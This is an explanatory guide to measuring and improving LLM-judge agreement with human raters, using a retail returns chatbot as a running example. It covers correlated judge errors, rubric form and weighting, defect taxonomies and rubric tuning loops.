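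Random noise doesn't explain this gap. If we use the judge-judge and human-human correlations as the reliabilities in the correction for attenuation, the corrected correlation between judges and people is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. So on linguistic acceptability, the judges' shared view is only moderately related to the people's shared view.

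Calling hallucinations subjective is odd, since whether an answer contains invented facts is usually a factual question. However, the judges' instructions prohibited looking anything up. Even when a criterion has a factual answer, judges may need a way to find it before they can match people's judgements.

### Angles between raters

The study expresses its results as angles. Subtracting a rater's average from each of their scores leaves numbers that define an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. If two raters' scores rise and fall together, their arrows point the same way, even if one rater is harsher or uses less of the scale. If their scores are unrelated, the arrows are at right angles. The cosine of the angle equals the correlation (ignoring its sign), so an angle of 60° means a correlation of 0.5.

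With several criteria, each rater has several arrows, which together span a flat surface or its equivalent in more dimensions. Principal angles compare two such surfaces. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each surface. Each later angle is between the closest remaining pair at right angles to those already used. For comparisons across all criteria, the study reports the largest principal angle, which is a strict test because one badly matched direction can push it close to 90°.

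Unrelated sets of scores for hundreds of answers are nearly always close to 90° apart, so an angle means little without a comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues randomly shuffled the human scores and got angles of about 88.7° on each criterion of the daily-life benchmark. Every judge had a smaller angle than every shuffle on all three criteria. The judges' scores tracked something that people also care about, but less closely than another person's scores would.

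On the health benchmark, the judges barely beat the shuffled scores, with an average angle of 88.1° against 88.8°. When they chose the better of two answers, κ was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. The judges tended to reward medically complete answers, while people gave weight to whether care was affordable and the answer reassuring. This looks like Messick's problem of measuring too little. But the benchmark merges 15 annotators into one reference, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with one another, and some of the disagreement between judges and people may come from noise in that reference.

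Further training had limited benefit. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on human-labelled health answers. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than all of it, but their average angle from the human scores stayed at 87–88°. The models used more of the scale but had learned little about which answers people preferred. The best results came from showing a trained model some human-rated examples while it judged, which raised its correlation with people to 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. That correlation is still low, and the team tried this method on only one model family.

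The study has only one checkable criterion, and the gap varied a lot by language. The judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. The general pattern is convincing for these benchmarks, but the shop can't assume that the 58% and 66% figures apply to its own judges.

### Comparing judges and people fairly

Many evaluations correlate an LLM judge's scores with the average of several human raters, then compare the result with the correlation between two individual raters. This favours the judge, because averaging removes some of the human noise. On task quality, the judges' average correlation with a single person was 0.418, below the human-human figure of 0.474. When the same judge scores were compared with the average of all three people, the correlation was 0.519, so the judges seemed to do better than the people.

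The attenuation formula predicts this rise. One person's reliability is 0.474, so the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.474 / (1 + 2 × 0.474) = 0.73

and the judges' correlation should increase to 0.418 × √(0.73 / 0.474) = 0.519. The better reference accounts for all of the improvement.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead leave out one person at a time and compare both that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the judges were on average 60.7° from this reference (a correlation of about 0.49), and the person left out was 56.4° from it (about 0.55). The gap was 4.3°, compared with 11.0° on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° on hallucinations. The best judge did slightly better than the person left out on task quality, but no judge did better on the other two criteria.

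The shop can do the same with three panel members. If it has only two, it should compare one judge with one of the members, and the two members with each other.

### Why more judges may not help

Averaging several judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Give each judge's error a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of K judges contains K separate variances and K(K − 1) covariances of size ρ, all divided by K². Its error variance is therefore

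(K + K(K − 1)ρ) / K² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If five judges make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves 20% of the original error variance. If their errors correlate at 0.6, averaging leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68%, about as much as one and a half independent judges would. Ten judges leave 64%, and adding more can't reduce it below 60%. An error here is a departure from what the stakeholders want, so the shop can estimate the correlation only by comparing the judges' scores with its panel's.

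The judges in the geometry study show the same limit. These are the angles between the average of K judges and the two-person reference, with the figures for an unlimited number extrapolated from the trend:

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
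| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality. On the other criteria, even an unlimited number of judges would do slightly worse than one person. Adding judges still helped, and on hallucinations the final gap is less than one degree. Five judges might be worthwhile for a team that needs rough scores, but 50 probably wouldn't do much better.

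Using different kinds of judge may not make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The judges marked 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks and divided into nine sets. On all seven sets that mostly used ordered score levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On essays by English learners, for example, average weighted κ was 0.38 between the judges in Jev's group and 0.18 between those judges and the labels.

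The researchers then compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with the verdicts of the three LLM judges. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50.3%, after accounting for each judge's general tendency to give that wrong answer. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the judges' median verdict never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

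Some of these "errors" are open to question. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters themselves disagreed. The human raters also had each benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges read criteria the researchers had written, so the judges may have missed rating conventions that those criteria left out. A judge can also agree more with other judges than with people and still do as well as a human rater. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels at least as well as individual raters matched their colleagues' average.

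Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So even if the shop buys its second judge from another company, both judges may make the same mistakes.

### Agreement on the surface

Judges may also agree because they all respond to the same superficial features. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. One output was an investor pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. All three judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

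Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant knowledge, list its own likely biases and write a rubric for the task before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed less than before, but two of them now gave much lower scores to an illegal plan.

The same procedure lowered agreement more generally. The average correlation between judges dropped from 0.643 to 0.426 for one of the two writing models tested, and from 0.667 to 0.529 for the other. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features. They may be right, but each judge was now using a different rubric, which would lower agreement even if the earlier scores had been sound. Rubric differences had a large effect in their own results. When the judges wrote their rubrics independently, their scores correlated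 at only about 0.24 in one comparison. Giving them the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", restored 62% of the total agreement, although each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. These figures compare judges only with one another, so we can't tell from them which scores people would have preferred.

The study also shows how averaging can make agreement look better. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. The rankings matched more closely because averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of the noise and because the models differed greatly in quality. Two judges can agree that the shop's new chatbot is better than the old one and still disagree about which of its replies are good. Agreement on rankings is enough for a leaderboard, but training that rewards single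 replies depends on agreement about individual replies.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is still useful, because low agreement limits how well a judge can match the panel. If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.25, their expected correlation with even a perfect reference is at most 0.5. The shop can therefore reject a very noisy judge before paying a panel to grade anything.

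Agreement between raters is stronger evidence that a mark is right when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose two raters each judge "correct policy" accurately 80% of the time, whether the right mark is a pass or a fail. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of replies and both wrong on 4%, so a mark they agree on is right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If their errors correlate at 0.6, they are both right on 73.6% and both wrong on 13.6%, so an agreed mark is right only 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, an agreed mark is right 80% of the time, the same as a mark from one rater.

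Checkable criteria are the other favourable case. The judges in the geometry study came closest to people on task quality, and two of them together did better than one person. Song and colleagues found that recalling relevant knowledge raised the correlation between judges by 0.22 for education tasks and 0.27 for academic ones, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. They suggest that shared professional standards give judges something definite to agree on. The investor pitch shows the limit of this argument, because the ban was a checkable fact and no judge checked it. So the shop's judges need to be given the returns policy.

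If an LLM judge is given the policy and agrees with an employee who processes returns on "correct policy", that is fairly good evidence that the grade is right, since the two are likely to make different mistakes. Agreement between two LLM judges on tone would be much weaker evidence. Before relying on either kind of agreement, the shop can use the panel's grades to look for shared errors. For example, the panel might find 50 replies with invented deadlines, 20 of which judge A wrongly passed. If judge B passed 16 of those 20 but only 3 of the other 30, the two judges are mostly missing the same false deadlines. The shop could then write a short program that compares every number of days in a reply with the policy, instead of adding a third LLM judge.

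## Choosing the form of the rubric

The shop's rubric has three criteria, pass/fail marks and weights of 3, 2 and 1, and nobody tested any of those choices. Staff should settle the rubric's form before they start on the wording, because if they change the form halfway through tuning, they have to score all the replies again.

### One overall score or separate criteria

A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric has raters score each criterion separately. Malaquias et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that a single score forces a judge to weigh many qualities at once, which requires a strong judge and hides the reasons for the score. Chen and colleagues add that one number doesn't help anyone diagnose a fault. If the chatbot's average drops from 0.8 to 0.7, staff can't tell from the score whether the chatbot has become rude or started inventing deadlines.

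Scoring criteria separately doesn't always raise agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scoring students' economics answers disagreed on most criteria but agreed more on overall performance. Perhaps they credited the same strengths under different criteria.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several choices of rubric form with two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used two datasets that people had already scored. The first contained school essays from three assignments, and each essay had an overall score and separate scores on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The second contained 250 chatbot outputs. Three experts had rated how well each output followed its instructions, both on a 1-to-5 scale and by answering yes/no questions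 about each requirement.

The human scores stayed the same, and only the judges' rubrics changed. The edited version used a separate call for each criterion and added three scored examples, along with any available background from the human raters' guidelines. The table shows Kendall's τ between the judges' scores and the human scores, averaged over the criteria for the essays.

| Task | Judge | Overall score | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | Edited criteria |
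|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay assignment 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essay assignment 4 | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Llama | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essay assignment 6 | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

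The first column of figures compares overall scores and the others compare scores on the criteria, so they have different targets. A fairer test of splitting the rubric into criteria is whether a judge's separate scores can predict people's overall ranking. In five of the eight combinations of task and judge, even the best analytic version did this worse than the original overall rubric. On assignment 1, τ fell from 0.44 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from 0.58 to 0.47 for Llama. The other three combinations improved by 0.015 or less.

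Huynh and colleagues attribute some of this to their conservative way of combining criteria. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one, so a single conflicting criterion left the pair undecided. For instructions, they used the share of "yes" answers, which weights every requirement equally. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't try a weighted total on the same scores, so we can't tell how much the method mattered.

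They also suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complex, as it was for assignment 1. On that assignment, GPT-4o matched people better on most criteria than on the overall score. But Llama did worse on every criterion, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

The judges also did better where people agreed. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's τ for the overall score was 0.79 when all three experts gave the same rating and 0.22 when no two did.

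### RAND's case for a simpler rubric

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of grading with an LLM:

- Single rubric: the judge gets the instructions and a description of each score in one call.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the judge checks each item on the experts' list in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
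- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the error.

They tested five models on four expert-graded benchmarks, covering student essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, biology answers and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade as a percentage of the scale. Each cell shows the result for the single rubric, then for the split version, which is criteria decomposition for the first two benchmarks and the list of items for the other two.

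| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

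The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of 20 comparisons, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their main result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, is less relevant here because it comes from comparing these models with weaker judges that also used the single rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better judge.

Whether separate criteria help depends largely on how the experts graded. The essay graders gave one holistic score, so a judge with a split rubric had to rebuild that score from parts. The rubric for harmful requests also rules some responses out entirely, such as harmful text that doesn't do what the user asked. A weighted sum can still give those responses partial credit, which may be why splitting did so badly there. The biology experts marked answers against a list. Using the same list helped the three weaker models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku improving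 by almost 11 points. The two stronger models did slightly worse, but by less than the margin of error.

How well a rubric is split into criteria also matters. A model wrote the criteria, and the team tuned their weights on 85 synthetic examples. With the structure the team chose for essays, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 9.0% on synthetic essays but 14.2% on real ones.

LLM judges can apply criteria that people have written carefully about as accurately as people can. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had newer models check one pass/fail criterion at a time, after removing criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases. On research reports, the best judge reached 94.7% and people reached 94.5%. On logs of coding agents,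 another judge reached 89.4% and people reached 90.5%.

The shop should use separate criteria for the things its panel judges separately. If compliance staff already check the policy separately, giving it its own criterion should help the rubric match stakeholders' judgements. If the panel only decides whether it would send a reply, an overall score is probably closer to what it wants. The shop can also record that decision alongside the separate marks, to check whether their total agrees with it.

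### General or written for one task

A general rubric covers all the shop's mail, while a task-specific one covers a single message, with criteria such as "says that headphones bought six weeks ago are past the 30-day limit". The task-specific rubric leaves raters less to interpret, so they should agree more often. Their scores should also match stakeholders' judgements better, provided the rubric's writer has the facts right.

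The drawback of writing criteria for each request is the labour. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI agents that research a question and write a report. Experts wrote its 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, and the whole project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of that labour by having a model derive 44,102 criteria for 144 requests from Wikipedia. This works for checking coverage of known facts, but Wikipedia is no source of criteria for things like refusing a refund politely.

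The shop can keep its general criteria and attach the purchase date and the relevant policy clause to each email. That should provide much of the benefit of a specific rubric without anyone writing a new one each time.

### Pass/fail or graded

Sharma and colleagues compared the marks of three LLM judges with those of nine experts on 303 reports. The raters could mark a criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The average macro F1 was about 0.55, and it rose to 0.73 when the team merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

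Raters in this comparison used a three-point scale, and the team regrouped their marks into two grades afterwards. Some of the gain also comes from the higher chance of agreeing by luck when there are fewer grades. If the three grades were equally common, a judge guessing at random would score 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. Under this assumption, the real judges still improved relative to chance, but by less than the 20-point gain suggests.

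Merging also discards information. The best research agent met 67.7% of its rubrics with half credit for partial success and 61.5% without it. If we ignore negative criteria, this means about 12% of the available points were on partly met criteria, which the two-point scale treats as complete failures. The loss didn't change the ranking of the three agents, but it matters more for single replies. For example, "Electronics have a 30-day limit" is more useful to the headphones customer than no answer, even if it doesn't say whether the return can go ahead.

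Finer scores are also useful in training, where tied replies give a model nothing to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. The scores reduced ties in all eight settings, and models trained with them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the scores didn't consistently make the two judges more accurate, and one became less accurate in all four of its settings. Accuracy here means agreement with verdicts from three stronger models.

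In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues make a sensible compromise: they collect three grades, keep them on record and merge them into two for scoring. On 3,695 judgements, merging raised macro F1 against human labels from 0.81 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.72 to 0.84 for Qwen 3.8 Max and from 0.63 to 0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek rose from last place to second because much of its disagreement with people was about the line between partial success and failure. The shop could do the same, or split a criterion that often gets "partly met" into two pass/fail ones.

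### How many criteria

Using more criteria makes it easier to locate a fault and reduces the effect of random scoring errors on the total. But with 26 criteria, the average in ResearchRubrics, each one counts for less than 4% of the total if the weights are equal, so an important failure can barely change the score.

In RAND's trials on synthetic essays, splitting the rubric into more subcriteria did not consistently reduce the error. With the same two models doing the splitting and grading, the error was 9.3% with four subcriteria, 10.7% with twelve and 8.6% with sixteen. The shop should add a criterion only when it captures something new that the panel cares about, because two versions of the same check will agree closely but count one quality twice.

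### Examples at each score

An example can show a rater where "polite" ends and "abrupt" begins, which should raise agreement. Scores also match stakeholders' judgements better if the panel would give the example the same score. But the effect can depend on the judge. On essay assignment 1, moving from separate calls to the edited rubric, which added examples and context, raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria, while Llama's fell clearly on three. For word choice, τ rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama. On assignment 6, both judges improved on every criterion.

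The two judges agreed with each other more on 12 of the 13 essay criteria, including word choice. A team that checked only this agreement would have approved an edit that moved Llama's scores further from people's scores.

Examples seem to help most when they match the task. For instruction following, the examples came from other instructions with different questions, and neither judge changed detectably. More examples aren't always better. The overall essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's τ from 0.44 to 0.39 on assignment 1 but slightly raised both judges' τ on assignment 6. The original examples for assignment 1 included explanations of their scores, and those explanations may have been what helped.

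Short examples inside a criterion can also help. In ResearchRubrics, adding them in brackets raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points, whereas having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, in one case from 0.76 to 0.56. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The experts probably marked the reports against the original criteria, in which case the judge was also applying different wording from theirs. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the background came from the human raters' own guidelines. If a model drafts additions to the shop's rubric, the panel should approve them before they go in.

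### One call or one per criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch ask each question in a separate call to limit the halo effect, where the judgement on one criterion influences the judgements on others. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's τ with people was 0.46 with separate calls but 0.17 with all the questions in one call, because the judge was then heavily biased towards "yes". Separate calls also raised agreement between GPT-4o and Llama from 0.19 to 0.67. On the essays, separate calls made less difference and sometimes lowered agreement.

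Newer judges have the same problem. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in a single call, every model they tested did worse, often by 10 points or more. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in seven of eight settings.

Halo may not be the main reason. Sunkavalli first found at least as much halo in LLM essay judges as in trained people, but a closer comparison on the same scoring scheme showed no credible excess over human raters. A judge may instead overlook things when it has a long list to check. Either way, separate calls are the safer default for both aims. They cost more because each call has to repeat the message, the reply and the policy.

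### Weights and hard requirements

Weights don't affect whether raters agree on a single mark, but they do affect how closely raters agree on the total. If the shop gave tone most of the weight, a disagreement about tone would change the total more than an equally large disagreement about anything else. For matching stakeholders' judgements, the main question is whether a reply can fail at something essential and still score well.

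ResearchRubrics gives criteria weights from −5 to +5 and calls those weighted ±4 or ±5 "mandatory". But its scoring formula simply adds the weights up, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion and still score highly. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the score a response could keep if it failed one core criterion and met all the others. In the worst case for each of 60 expert-written rubrics, the response kept 95% on average.

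They also report that 10 of 48 rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria, as judged by an "expert panel" of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5. This shows that a model disagreed with the experts' weights, and the experts may have been right.

DRBench Pro provides better evidence that the scoring formula matters. Its criteria form a tree, and its formula gives credit both for covering many branches and for following them in depth. Three experts gave 72 reports overall ratings. Scores computed with this formula had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those ratings, while a plain count of the criteria met, based on the same marks, had a correlation of 0.60.

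### Checking for defects with RIFT

The same paper by Aich and colleagues revises RIFT, the taxonomy of rubric defects that includes the "subjective" label. Experts critiqued 85 rubrics over four rounds, with three experts per rubric, until new rubrics showed no new kinds of defect. The revised taxonomy lists nine defects, each with rules for when it applies. The first three in the table are mainly a risk to agreement between raters, and the other six to alignment with stakeholders.

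| Defect | What it means | Example at the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words have no examples or rules | "Polite and professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | Raters lack what they need to check a fact | "Correct policy" without the policy |
| Non-atomic | One mark covers several requirements | "Accurate, complete and friendly" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers something the task requires | No check that the reply answers the question |
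| Rigid | The rubric demands more than the task does | The reply must use the words "return window" |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Polite" and "courteous" |
| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | One point per apology |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards the wrong goal | Talking the customer out of a return |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points make up for a major failure | A false deadline costs only half the score |

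Two staff members can go through the list separately and compare notes before anyone scores a reply. They shouldn't leave the job to a language model. Aich and colleagues planted single defects in sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It gave the right answer 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier using measurements such as how relevant each criterion is to the task was right 75.0% of the time, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which the shop can't do with a first draft.

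One of those measurements, average relevance, can also be misleading. Merging criteria raised it because a combined criterion covers more of the task, but the merging made the rubric worse. A high relevance score is therefore not a good reason for the shop to combine "correct policy" with "answers the question".

### The returns rubric, before and after

The shop's draft has at least two of these defects, subjective language and miscalibrated weighting. Staff might also decide that a refusal should tell customers what else they can do, which the draft doesn't cover. A revised version could look like this:

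| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct policy | Weight 3. Every statement about returns matches the written policy | Hard requirement. Every deadline, fee and condition in the reply matches the attached policy. Fails: "You have 60 days to return headphones" |
| Answers the question | Weight 2. The reply tells the customer whether the return can go ahead | Weight 2. The reply says whether this order can go back. If the chatbot had no purchase date, asking for it or explaining the 30-day limit also passes |
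| Next step | None | Weight 1. The reply names something the customer can do now, such as making a warranty claim if the headphones are faulty |
| Tone | Weight 1. The reply is polite and professional | Weight 1. Met: "I'm sorry, but the 30-day limit has passed." Partly met: "No. The limit is 30 days." Not met: "You should have read the policy." Only "met" earns the point |

The criteria stay general, but raters now see the order record as well as the policy. The judge marks each criterion in its own call, so each reply takes four calls instead of three. Staff keep a record of the "partly met" marks for tone in case the panel later wants to give credit for them.

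The friendly reply with the false deadline, which used to score 0.5, now fails outright. The blunt reply, which used to score at least 5/6, passes on policy but gets only 2 of the 4 points (0.5), because it answers the question but is abrupt and offers no next step. A reply that apologises, refuses and mentions a possible warranty claim gets all 4. If the panel would send the blunt reply as it is, 0.5 is too low, and the shop should reduce the weight on "next step" or drop it.

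## Tuning a rubric to stakeholders' judgements

Once staff have settled the rubric's form, they can start on its wording. They need replies that the reference panel has judged without seeing the rubric. For "correct policy", panel members could answer a plain question about each reply, such as "Would this mislead the customer about returns?" Staff can then test every edit against the panel's answers.

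### The tuning loop

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, automate a loop that a small team could also run by hand:

1. Split the judged outputs into one group for finding errors, one for checking edits and a test set. (The first two make up the development set.) Wang and colleagues used 65%, 15% and 20% of their data.
2. Have the judge score outputs from the first group under the current rubric and give a sentence or two of reasons for each score.
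3. Compare the scores with the human ones, and sort the errors by criterion and by whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.
4. Group the errors by cause and propose an edit.
5. Score the second group under the edited rubric. Keep the edit only if the match with the human scores improves.
6. Repeat with fresh outputs from the first group. Stop after three rejected edits in a row or when the outputs run out, then score the test set.

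The judge's reasons help with step 4 because the same error can have different causes. A judge that passes a false deadline may have misread the criterion or never checked the order date.

Suppose the shop's panel has judged 200 replies, chosen to include many bad ones. Staff use 100 to find errors and 50 to check edits, and keep the other 50 as a test set. On the first 100, the judge and the panel disagree 19 times about "correct policy", 11 times about tone, 6 times about "next step" and 4 times about "answers the question". Staff start with the policy criterion because it is a hard requirement.

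In 16 of the 19 cases, the judge passed a reply that the panel failed. Eleven of those replies tell a customer whose 30 days are over that there is "still time", without naming a deadline. The criterion requires every deadline in the reply to match the policy, and the judge found no deadline to compare. So staff add two sentences to the criterion: "Use the order date to work out whether the return is still possible. Fail any reply that states or implies otherwise."

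They then score the 50 checking replies under both versions. A confusion table counts each combination of the panel's mark and the judge's:

| Panel's mark | Old wording: judge passes | Old wording: judge fails | New wording: judge passes | New wording: judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (30 replies) | 28 | 2 | 26 | 4 |
| Fail (20 replies) | 8 | 12 | 3 | 17 |

Judge-human agreement rises from 80% to 86% and κ from 0.56 to 0.71, so staff keep the edit. The judge now catches five more misleading replies but wrongly fails two more good ones. Both refuse a late return and suggest a warranty claim, and the judge treated that suggestion as a promise that the headphones could be returned. Staff can deal with that in the next round. With so few replies, the gain could be luck, which is why staff don't use the test set for tuning.

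κ counts false alarms and missed misleading replies alike, so the shop should decide in advance how many false alarms it would accept for each extra misleading reply caught.

### What the loop gained, and where it failed

Wang and colleagues tested their loop on ten short-answer questions from school tests. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the rubrics and scored the answers, and a stronger one, GPT-5.4 Thinking, diagnosed the errors. The loop edited general instructions for writing rubrics, and the small model wrote a new rubric from each version. Each question was run with three different starting instructions, for a total of 30 runs, most of which took three to seven rounds. Quadratic weighted κ with the human scores rose on the test set in 27 of the runs, with a median gain of 31%.

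The experts' rubrics did worse than no rubric on four of the ten questions. The tuned rubrics mostly beat them, by a median of 7.7%. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the tuned rubrics were better in general. The experts' rubrics relied on phrases that human markers can interpret, while the tuned ones spelled out what to look for in a way that suited the model. They might not work any better for people or a different judge.

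The loop made results worse in two runs, both on a question where human markers judged how critical a stance the student took. In one of them, the judge initially scored 51 answers too high (1 where people gave 0) and 11 too low (0 where people gave 1). After tuning, it scored 9 too high and 82 too low. κ on the test set fell from 0.525 to 0.480, even though the loop had accepted only edits that raised κ on the checking set.

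In those two runs, the model started with instructions to list key elements and count them. Each edit made the elements stricter, but the human markers were judging overall quality. A one-sentence starting instruction that didn't mention counting led to the best result on this question (0.598). If one kind of error shrinks while the opposite kind grows, the problem may be the form of the shop's criterion, which further rewording won't fix.

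### Searching for criteria with preference pairs

The panel could also pick the better reply in each pair instead of marking every reply. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives a rubric from such choices. Its method, called Auto-Rubric in an earlier version of the paper, searches for the rubric text that most often leads a judge to pick the reply people preferred.

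The method starts with one pair of replies at a time, because no program could try every possible wording of the criteria. A model writes criteria to explain why people preferred one reply, and a judge applies them to the same pair. If the judge picks the other reply, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

A program then pools the criteria from many pairs and selects a small, varied set. It converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and repeatedly adds the criterion that most increases the range of meanings covered. For example, once the set includes "polite", adding "courteous" extends that range by almost nothing. The process stopped after 70 pairs, when new batches no longer added much, and produced about 60 criteria grouped under five headings.

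These rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preference judgements, from 74.4% to 80.9%. A specialised model of the same size scored 78.2% after training on 26 million preference pairs. This comparison overstates the effect of the 70 pairs behind the rubrics, because Qwen3-8B could already broadly tell good replies from bad ones, and the pairs mainly helped to select and state the criteria.

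Simpler prompts sometimes did as well as the learned rubric. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, a fixed prompt adapted from another benchmark scored 83.2% on RewardBench2, and the learned rubric scored 82.3%. Across four benchmarks, though, the learned rubric averaged about three points higher than the fixed prompt. It improved a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, by only 0.2 points on RewardBench2.

The selection step also selects criteria for variety rather than accuracy. If one panel member once preferred a reply because of its exclamation mark, a criterion about exclamation marks could survive only because it is unlike the others. *PReMISE*, by contrast, uses preferences when selecting criteria. The shop's staff should at least read the final list and delete any criterion the panel wouldn't defend.

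### Splitting criteria that are too broad

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), needs no human labels. A model first proposes criteria based on a prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to separate them.

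Two filters then discard some of the proposed criteria. One removes those that overlap with existing criteria, and the other removes those that score a weak model's response above a strong model's, on the assumption that the strong model's is better. The process ends once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

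The last step reduces the weight of criteria that tend to rise and fall together. If Σ is the matrix of covariances between the criteria's scores, the weights are

w = Σ^(−1/2) × (1, 1, …, 1)

Suppose three criteria have the same variance. "Polite" and "courteous" correlate at 0.8, and "correct policy" is unrelated to both. The formula gives "correct policy" a weight of 1 and the other two about 0.75 each, so politeness gets a total weight of about 1.5 instead of 2. The formula doesn't account for which criterion stakeholders care about most.

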